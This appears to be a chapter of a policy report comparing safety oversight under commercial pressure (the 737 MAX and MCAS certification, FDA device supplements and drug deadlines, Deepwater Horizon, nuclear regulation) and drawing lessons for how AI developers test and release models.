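Credit-rating agencies show how badly commercial dependence can end. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2011 that structured products, which include mortgage securities, brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006, up from 33 percent in 2000. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, including about 30 every working day in 2006. It later downgraded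 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received the top rating in 2006.

The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, but also faulty computer models, the pursuit of market share and too few staff for the work. The figures therefore don't show how much of the damage came from the conflict of interest alone. Unlike Moody's, several AI evaluators refuse payment from the companies they assess. But AI evaluators have less bargaining power than Moody's had, because a developer can usually launch without any outside verdict, while a bank needed a rating to sell many of its securities. Like the banks, drug companies pay fees to the American regulator that reviews their products, but they cannot switch to another one.

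### When caution pays

Some commercial forces give companies reasons to test for longer. Liability is the most direct, because a company that has to compensate victims bears more of the harm. If liability raised the larger company's loss in the illustration from $30 billion to $100 billion, its best testing time would rise from 40 days to 64 days.

That effect is limited, since no company can pay out more than it has. Insurance would not remove this limit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims must also be able to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be hard when an attacker has used several.

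Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is not a flaw in the filing. But the gap Chakravorti describes is the same as the one between $30 billion and $300 billion in the illustration.

Anthropic's legal form could narrow that gap. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the larger company in the illustration gave the other $270 billion of harm a fifth of the weight of its own losses, it would test for 61 days instead of 40. In practice, the weight Anthropic gives such harm depends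 on its directors. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust.

A business that lets an AI model handle its files has good reason to want a well-tested one, but customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt legitimate work. In September 2026, Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That reduction could come from weaker safeguards or from more accurate ones. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks.

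The US government punished Anthropic for refusing to lift its restriction on uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay purchases. A reputation for caution can therefore drive away some customers as well as attract others.

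Rivalry can also raise standards. Altman pledged employee-level access in September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge and details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public. Outsiders could tell that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's pledge because the assessors had kept the right to publish the conditions they worked under.

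## What happens when new versions are approved as changes to old ones?

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft or medical implant can usually ask the regulator to review only what has changed. This is cheaper and quicker than a full review, so a company racing a rival has good reason to present its next product as a version of the last one. The effects are easier to study in these two industries than in AI because their regulators keep records of what they approved and how.

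### How regulators approve an airliner

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Every aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Safety standards change, so the FAA has to decide which ones apply when a manufacturer modifies an old design. It uses the changed product rule, described in its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026). If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Otherwise it can apply to amend the old one. The changed parts, and any parts they affect, normally have to meet current standards,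 but the manufacturer can ask to use older standards where a newer one would add little to safety or be impractical to meet.

The FAA also delegates much of the checking. For more than 50 years, it has let some of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that delegation should cover well-understood, low-risk designs so that the FAA's engineers can examine new or safety-critical ones. In practice, delegation goes much further. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

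### Why Boeing chose a variant

Boeing had been planning to replace the 737 with a new aircraft. In December 2010, its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A few months later, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. Updating the 737 also let airlines move their 737 pilots to the new model, the 737 MAX, without expensive simulator training.

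The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. In its application, Boeing compared the MAX with the previous generation, the 737 NG, and listed 201 significant changes. The FAA decided in July 2012 that the MAX was a "significant product level change", so current standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception.

Boeing asked for several exceptions to standards introduced since 1967. One was for a system that displays faults in the cockpit and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common in newly certified airliners since 1982. In an internal presentation, Boeing staff warned that installing one would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and affect pilot training. Boeing argued that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA agreed. Some experts think the system might have reduced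 the pilots' confusion in the two crashes that followed.

Boeing therefore measured its changes from the newest 737 but met some standards that dated from much older versions. Both choices made the review lighter, because it did not have to assess how far the design had moved from the 1967 aircraft or identify everywhere the design fell short of the 2012 standards.

### How the flight-control software grew

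The MAX's engines were too large to fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres, this made the nose more likely to rise, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

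Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed, Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight. There was a sound engineering reason to let the software move the stabilizer further, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed. The Seattle Times reported the main differences between the two versions in 2019.

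| | Version in the early safety analysis | Version on the aircraft that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| What activated it | A steep angle to the air and a high g-force | A steep angle to the air, measured by one sensor |
| Furthest it could move the stabilizer at a time | About 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Where it worked | High-speed flight | High-speed and low-speed flight |

The new limit was about four times the old one and more than half of the stabilizer's full nose-down travel. MCAS could also reset after the pilots corrected it and push the nose down again. Barkett and colleagues point out that each change was assessed as acceptable. But the changes made one another more dangerous. A false reading from a single sensor had mattered much less when MCAS also needed a high g-force to activate and could move the stabilizer only slightly.

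None of the certification documents Boeing submitted to the FAA covered the increase, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but Courthouse News reports that the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. The FAA had also missed earlier chances to look closely at the software. Boeing mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the larger engines and other differences, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020).

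Boeing had a reason to keep attention off MCAS. In notes of a 2013 meeting, an employee wrote that stressing its novelty might have a "greater certification and training impact". In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about that test. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and points out that it repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could know that MCAS existed without knowing how powerful it had become.

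On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 sent MCAS readings that wrongly showed the nose was too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

### Who checked the work

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) traced how the FAA divided the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, leaving 12 for itself, down from 59. The delegated plans included those for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

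These counts show who did the checking but not how many hours it took. Boeing's staff may have spent as long on each plan as FAA engineers would have, but their checking was less independent. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some of them raised concerns about the MAX inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

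Delegation does not always lead to disaster. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although manufacturers did most of their own certification work. Engineers who design an aircraft often understand it better than a regulator can. Still, most flights in that period were on designs that had been in service for years, so the safety record was weak evidence that delegation would work for new and powerful software.

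### Did the lighter review cause the crashes?

During the MAX programme, scrutiny fell as the stakes rose. The share of certification plans that the FAA kept for itself, one measure of scrutiny, fell from 68 percent to 13 percent. The power of MCAS over the aircraft, the best measure of the stakes, grew about fourfold.

Investigators disagree about how much the type of certificate mattered. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts whether applying for a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features that the MAX lacked. The House report, written by Democratic staff, also concludes that a new certificate might have exposed the danger.

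An international panel of aviation regulators took a middle position. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for separate changes. But the process did not adequately cover how changes add up, how they interact with the rest of the aircraft, or how pilots cope with them. Even the special committee wanted more attention to the effect of many changes over time.

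The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached a similar view in 2021, reporting that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The lighter review probably contributed to the crashes, although it was not their only cause. A new type certificate would have helped little if Boeing had still kept the final MCAS design from the FAA's certification engineers. An amended certificate might have been enough if independent engineers had examined that design, assumed that its one sensor would fail, and tested how ordinary pilots responded. The fixes support this view, since the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's power over the stabilizer as separate safety issues, each of which a careful review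 of the change could have found.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating certain safety reviews, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Both provisions address failures in the review of MCAS.

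The law also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. This would have stopped two more versions of the MAX, but shortly before the deadline Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features. A reasonable argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between versions benefit from similar cockpits. But the same argument will apply to every future version, and it grows stronger as airlines buy more of the old ones.

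Reform of the changed product rule has been slow. The inspector general's office recommended updating the rule in its 2021 audit, and that recommendation is still listed as open. In March 2026, more than five years after the law passed, the FAA extended the work of an advisory committee that was still developing objective criteria for when a change is large enough to need a new type certificate. The committee was also considering how to assess changes at the level of the whole aircraft.

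In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. An audit by the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The blowout resulted from a failure in building the aircraft rather than designing it, so it is not evidence against the new design rules, but it does show that the FAA still had trouble overseeing Boeing.

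The FAA has since begun to return some authority to Boeing, including the final approval of each new MAX, which the FAA took over in 2019. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX* reports that from September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff did these checks in alternate weeks and got comparable results, and the FAA then let Boeing resume the work. The test was sensible because the FAA compared Boeing's checks with its own before relying on them. It would have been stronger if Boeing's inspectors had not known which weeks counted, since people may work more carefully during a trial.

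Regulators also face pressure to approve aircraft faster. Aviation executives complain that long reviews now slow innovation and help foreign competitors, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*. In June 2026, the FAA proposed rules that it expects to cut the time and cost of certifying new and changed aircraft without reducing safety. Much of the saving would come from writing common exemptions and special conditions into the standards, so engineers wouldn't have to negotiate them for each aircraft.

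### Heart implants approved by supplement

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators are in the highest-risk class of American medical devices. Before selling a new one, a manufacturer normally submits clinical data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and obtains premarket approval. To change an approved device, the manufacturer files a supplement, which often requires no new tests in patients.

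The most demanding kind of supplement, for major changes, requires substantial clinical data. Others cover significant design changes, minor design changes that the FDA can settle quickly with the manufacturer, and changes in manufacturing. By law, the FDA may ask only for the "least burdensome" data it needs, as Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data* notes.

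*FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers every approval of a pacemaker, defibrillator or similar heart implant from 1979 to 2012. In that period the FDA gave 77 original approvals and approved 5,829 supplements, which are applications to change an already approved device. The median original approval had 50 supplements, and a quarter had 87 or more. About 37 percent of the supplements changed the device's design. Of the 64 supplements for significant changes that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012, only 15 included new data from patients.

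A small risk from each change can add up over so many supplements. If 37 percent of 50 supplements alter the design, a device goes through about 18 design changes. Suppose each has a 0.5 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that the review misses. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁸ ≈ 8.6 percent.

A regulator that looked at each supplement separately would see only the 0.5 percent.

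Recalls of two defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, made doctors worry about this system. Leads are the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. The FDA had approved both products as changes to earlier leads, without tests in patients. Fidelis leads tended to break, which could cause painful unnecessary shocks or stop the device from delivering a needed one. In Riata leads, the inner wires could wear through the insulation. By the time of the recalls, in 2007 and 2011, doctors had implanted about 268,000 Fidelis leads, and St. Jude had sold about 227,000 Riata leads. Removing a lead can injure or kill the patient, so many people had to keep one that might fail.

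A clinical trial of the Fidelis lead probably would not have prevented this. When Medtronic withdrew the lead, its data showed that about 2.3 percent had failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9 percent of an older model. At that rate, a six-month trial with 300 patients would have seen one or two Fidelis leads fail, and perhaps one of the older leads, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A much larger or longer trial might have revealed the difference, as might better laboratory tests of how the wire bends in the body. Closer monitoring after approval could have revealed it before so many patients received the lead.

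The evidence from implants is weaker than the evidence from the MAX. Rome and colleagues measured scrutiny by the type of review and whether there were new patient data. These devices keep people alive, so the stakes were always high, but the researchers did not measure whether the stakes rose. They also did not compare recall rates between devices approved by supplement and devices that had a full review. Their results show that lighter review was routine, and the two recalls show that dangerous devices passed it, but neither shows that full review would have stopped them.

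### Why regulators allow shortcuts

The FDA would have needed about 77 times as many full reviews if it had treated every supplement as a new device. Most supplements covered matters such as manufacturing, labels and packaging, not changes to the design, and a clinical trial of a new label would provide no useful information.

Delay can also hurt patients. Suppose a fault in an implant injures ten people a month and the manufacturer has a repair. A trial of the repaired version would take a year, during which the old one would injure 120 people. Suppose also that the repair might contain a new flaw, which the trial would certainly detect but which would otherwise injure 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting for the trial prevents more injuries than it allows only if the chance of such a flaw is above 12 percent. For a simple repair, the chance is probably far lower. For this reason,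 the FDA lets manufacturers make some changes that improve safety before it has approved them.

These arguments support quick review of small changes and repairs. They support it much less for a change like the expansion of MCAS, which gave software more power over an aircraft. The aircraft was not yet in service, so no passenger would have been hurt if Boeing had taken another three months to examine the change.

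### Change plans for medical AI

Medical AI software can change much more often than a pacemaker. The manufacturer of a program used to find tumours in scans might want to retrain it every few months on images from new hospitals. A separate application for each update would be slow, so in 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

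In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the new version must achieve, and the risks, including those of all the changes combined. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

How far performance can fall depends on which version the plan compares each update with. Suppose the approved program finds 95 percent of tumours, and the plan lets each update do up to one percentage point worse than the version it is compared with. If that is the previous version, ten updates could each pass and together bring the figure down to 85 percent. If it is the version the FDA reviewed, an update must find at least 94 percent of tumours to pass.

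Many medical devices reach the market because their manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to an existing device. Congress requires the manufacturer to use the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under a plan. Otherwise, companies could build a chain of devices in which each resembled the one before it, but the later ones didn't closely resemble anything the FDA had examined.

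The plans deliberately reduce the FDA's work per update, but they set the tests before anyone knows the results or faces a launch deadline. Their main weakness is that the manufacturer usually runs the tests itself, much as Boeing's staff checked its aircraft. They also suit changes that a company can describe in advance, such as retraining a tumour detector on new scans. A developer cannot list beforehand the abilities that its next general-purpose AI model will have.

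### Telling safe shortcuts from unsafe ones

The choice of baseline matters most, as it does for incremental AI releases and for the European Union's exemption for models similar to one already assessed. The previous version is a poor baseline because many small changes can add up to a large one. The first version has a drawback too, because after 50 years almost any 737 would count as a new aircraft, and the comparison would no longer help anyone decide which changes need attention. The best baseline is the last version that had a full review, and it should change only after another full review.

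To catch the problem with MCAS, the FAA's certification engineers needed to see the final version as well as a good baseline, and someone had to ask how that version would interact with a broken sensor and a surprised pilot. A shortened review is therefore safe only if it is reopened when the manufacturer makes a late change and covers everything the change affects. An AI developer can fail in the same way if it tests an early checkpoint, then gives the released model new tools and longer tasks and treats each addition as minor.

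The manufacturer should also not be the only one to decide whether a change is small. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to describe MCAS as an extension of an existing system, and the engineers who agreed may have believed it. The FAA can at least reject a manufacturer's classification and take back work it has delegated. Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's self-certification with the way AI companies test their own models, but AI companies have more freedom in one respect, because regulators were never responsible for most of that testing in the first place.

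Finally, a lighter review is safer when the manufacturer can undo the change. An AI company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, whereas a surgeon may be unable to remove a faulty lead safely. But the company cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published, and withdrawing a hosted model does not repair a computer network that the model has already helped someone break into.

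## Does scrutiny always fall as a technology matures?

Scrutiny can rise as a technology matures. The United States checked new drugs and nuclear plants much more closely after disasters, and parts of the stricter systems lasted for decades. Offshore drilling was more like the shuttle and the 737 MAX. Oil companies moved into much deeper water while the number of government inspectors barely changed, until a well blew out in 2010.

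### How drug approval became strict

In 1937, an American company dissolved an early antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical now used in antifreeze, and sold it as a liquid medicine. It killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the manufacturer could usually start selling the drug.

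The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Pregnant women took it in dozens of countries, and it caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data, which restarted the agency's 60-day review period each time.

In October 1962, Congress began requiring manufacturers to wait for the FDA's approval and to show in "adequate and well-controlled" trials that their drugs worked. The FDA typically took this to mean at least two trials, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. The law moved the burden of proof from the reviewer, who previously had to find a reason to stop a drug even when unsure about it, to the company, which now had to resolve the reviewer's doubts. For *Challenger*'s engineers,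 the burden had moved in the opposite direction.

The thalidomide disaster mostly spared the United States but still led to reform there, so a country can tighten its rules after seeing harm elsewhere. But thalidomide was only part of the reason for the reform. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble until the news about thalidomide broke and gave Congress a reason to pass it.

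### What happened to drug review afterwards

Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, traced how the FDA's work changed over the following decades.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review time | More than 3 years (1983) | Less than 1 year (2017) |
| New drugs supported by at least two main trials | 80.6% (1995–97) | 52.8% (2015–17) |
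| Median number of patients studied | 774 (1995–97) | 816 (2015–17) |
| Average yearly fees from drug companies | $66 million (1993–97) | $820 million (2013–17) |

The fall in review time is weak evidence that the FDA checks less. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA aims to decide by set deadlines. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so more people could work on an application at once. The time from the start of human testing to approval also stayed at about eight years. Companies spent about as long developing and testing a drug, but waited less time for the FDA's decision.

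The drop in the number of trials matters more, even though the number of patients hardly changed. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. If it were tested in one trial with twice as many patients, judged by the same standard, its chance would still be 1 in 40. A second trial also gives the FDA a chance to notice problems with how the first was run.

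*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* covers 273 new drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. It found that trial designs had become less rigorous but that trials lasted longer. Longer trials can reveal side effects that take months to appear, so the evidence did not get worse in every respect.

Faster review began largely as an exception for patients who could not wait. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested that they were dying while the FDA deliberated, and the agency created faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. By 2018, 81 percent of new drugs used at least one expedited programme. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than half of new approvals between 1980 and 2022 benefited from special designations or routes that did not require the drug to address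 an unmet need or improve on existing treatments. The original argument for speed is much weaker for those drugs.

Some scrutiny also shifted to the period after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order further studies and new safety warnings for drugs already on sale. Such studies can detect rare side effects that a trial of 800 patients would miss, but only after patients have taken the drug, so they can't fully replace a trial that would have caught the problem earlier.

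### Do deadlines make approvals worse?

Drug approval is a rare case where we can measure how a deadline affects safety checks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

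Carpenter's team first reported such problems in 14 percent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of the others. The FDA then found mistakes in the team's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's records were missing many too.

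Small errors matter because the corrected percentages represent only about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 belonged in the second group, the gap would shrink to about 10 percent versus 7 percent.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with 337 drugs. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study controlled for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and the company's experience.

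It also showed clearly that deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate of approval among drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. The rate did not peak in the sixth month before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it.

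The effect on safety is much less certain. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question using data they had cleaned and other factors they thought Carpenter's team had wrongly left out. They found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but his side had been right about some of the errors in 2008.

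A difficult drug might take the FDA longer to review and also be more likely to cause safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. But the most difficult drugs should then often miss the deadline, and those drugs are in the comparison group, which weakens this explanation. Deadlines may well have made some approvals less safe, but the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI's fixed launch date for GPT-4o put testers under similar pressure, though the FDA at least set its deadlines by a general rule, without regard to a rival's plans.

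### Offshore drilling

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling in American waters. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue.

Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf of Mexico waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). The Minerals Management Service ended that period with 60 inspectors in the region, nearly the same number as at the start. The inspectors also covered thousands of facilities in shallower water, so their total workload did not grow ninefold. But the new wells were the hardest to control if something went wrong, so inspection did not keep up where the stakes were rising fastest.

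Lack of money was part of the reason. Walter Cruickshank, the regulator's deputy director, told a presidential commission, "We were starved" (Snow, 2010, *Watching Government*). Even the oil industry agreed that the agency needed a decent budget.

The MMS also failed to act on warnings it already had. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, and its last resort is a pair of blades, called blind shear rams, that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Reports prepared for the agency in 2001, 2002 and 2004 cast doubt on whether the blades would work, and the first recommended two sets on every deepwater well. The MMS did not require a second set. Instead, from 2003, it made companies show in their permit applications that the blades could cut the pipe. An MMS engineer who reviewed applications in New Orleans later testified that nobody had told him to look for this information.

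In environmental reviews, each stage could rely on the one before. The MMS considered the effects of drilling at BP's Macondo well four times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. It first prepared two full impact statements and a shorter assessment. It then gave BP's plan for the well itself a categorical exclusion, which exempts a type of activity from detailed review because officials expect it to have no significant effect.

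The earlier reviews had not examined a major deepwater blowout; if they had, skipping the last one might have been reasonable. The 2007 impact statement called blowouts "rare events and of short duration" and put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels. The MMS had also excused many Gulf operators from describing how bad a blowout could be, and BP's plan for Macondo did not describe this.

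On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The explosion killed 11 people, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, more than 1,000 times the estimate. The presidential commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), told Congress that environmental review had broken down throughout the system. They also described years of pressure on the MMS to put revenue and quick permits ahead of safety.

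The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that the deepwater oil business had succumbed to "a false sense of security" because it was so profitable and had gone without a major crisis. This combined two mechanisms described earlier, false confidence from past success and the cost of delay.

More inspectors alone might not have prevented the disaster. Shortly before the blowout, the crew ran a pressure test that showed the cement seal had failed, but they judged the test a success. No regulation specified how to do the test or what counted as a pass, so an inspector would have had no rule to enforce.

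The Interior Department abolished the MMS on 18 June 2010 (*OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*) and later separated safety, leasing and revenue. In October 2011, Bromwich testified to Congress as director of a new bureau for safety and environmental enforcement (*Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, 2011). Graham and Reilly had wanted to go further, with a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency, but Congress did not pass the law this required. The new bureau stayed under the Interior Secretary, who was also responsible for leasing.

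### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny traced the accident partly to complacency. It reported that after years in which nuclear plants had not visibly hurt the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held back new operating licences for about a year. It also required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and expanded a recent programme that stationed its inspectors permanently at plants.

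The industry also created an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades, so a poor grade hurts a company's standing. It can also raise the company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer has used the grades in setting them.

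Companies had good reason to accept this. Graham and Reilly, who recommended a similar body for the oil industry, argued that everyone in an industry suffers when its worst performer has an accident. They wanted self-policing to supplement government inspection, and INPO has always worked alongside the NRC. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make staff more candid but prevents the public from judging its work.

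Even with two sets of inspectors, a serious problem went unnoticed for years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC had suspected cracks in lids of this type and had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this in large part to limit the financial cost to the owner.

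Pressure for lighter oversight has since grown. In 2019, the NRC's staff recommended shortening some inspections and doing others every three years instead of every two. The industry had pressed for cuts and pointed to the plants' improved performance. In June 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, directing the NRC to work more efficiently and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

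In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year. He also told it to remove unnecessary burdens from its inspection programme and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He argued in the order that the NRC had guarded against remote risks without giving enough weight to the drawbacks of having less nuclear power, noting that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Regulation was only part of the reason so few had, since high costs and weak demand for electricity had already led utilities to cancel many reactors before Three Mile Island.

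The safety record gives some support for lighter inspection. American plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. By the 3/n rule used earlier, this puts the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000, so the record alone is too short to show that plants meet it. The plants also built this record under the stricter inspections, so it can't show how they would perform with fewer. It is even weaker evidence about new reactor designs, which the 18-month deadline also covers.

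### How long does vigilance last?

In each of these industries, the government later relaxed some of what it had tightened. The table shows the time from each disaster to an early, clear example of this relaxation.

| Disaster | Stricter oversight | Later relaxation | Time since the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Proof that a drug works before sale, 1962 | Faster routes for urgent drugs, 1988 | 27 years |
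| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New safety requirements and more inspectors, from 1979 | Order to speed up licensing and lighten inspection, 2025 | 46 years |
| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | Stricter rules for controlling wells, 2016 | Interior Department loosens parts of those rules, 2019 | 9 years |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | New certification law, 2020 | Exemption from the deadline for modern crew alerts, 2022 | 3 to 4 years |

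The table does not show that vigilance now fades faster. A disaster in 2010 cannot yet have been followed by 30 years of strict rules, so recent cases can only add short intervals. The intervals also depend on which relaxation of the rules is counted. The 737 MAX exemption was narrow, and the 1962 requirement for well-controlled trials is still law.

Public attention probably fades sooner than the rules do. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how politicians could expect voters to turn back to energy costs as concern about the oil spill faded. A rule can outlast that shift, but the budget and staff to enforce it depend on later decisions.

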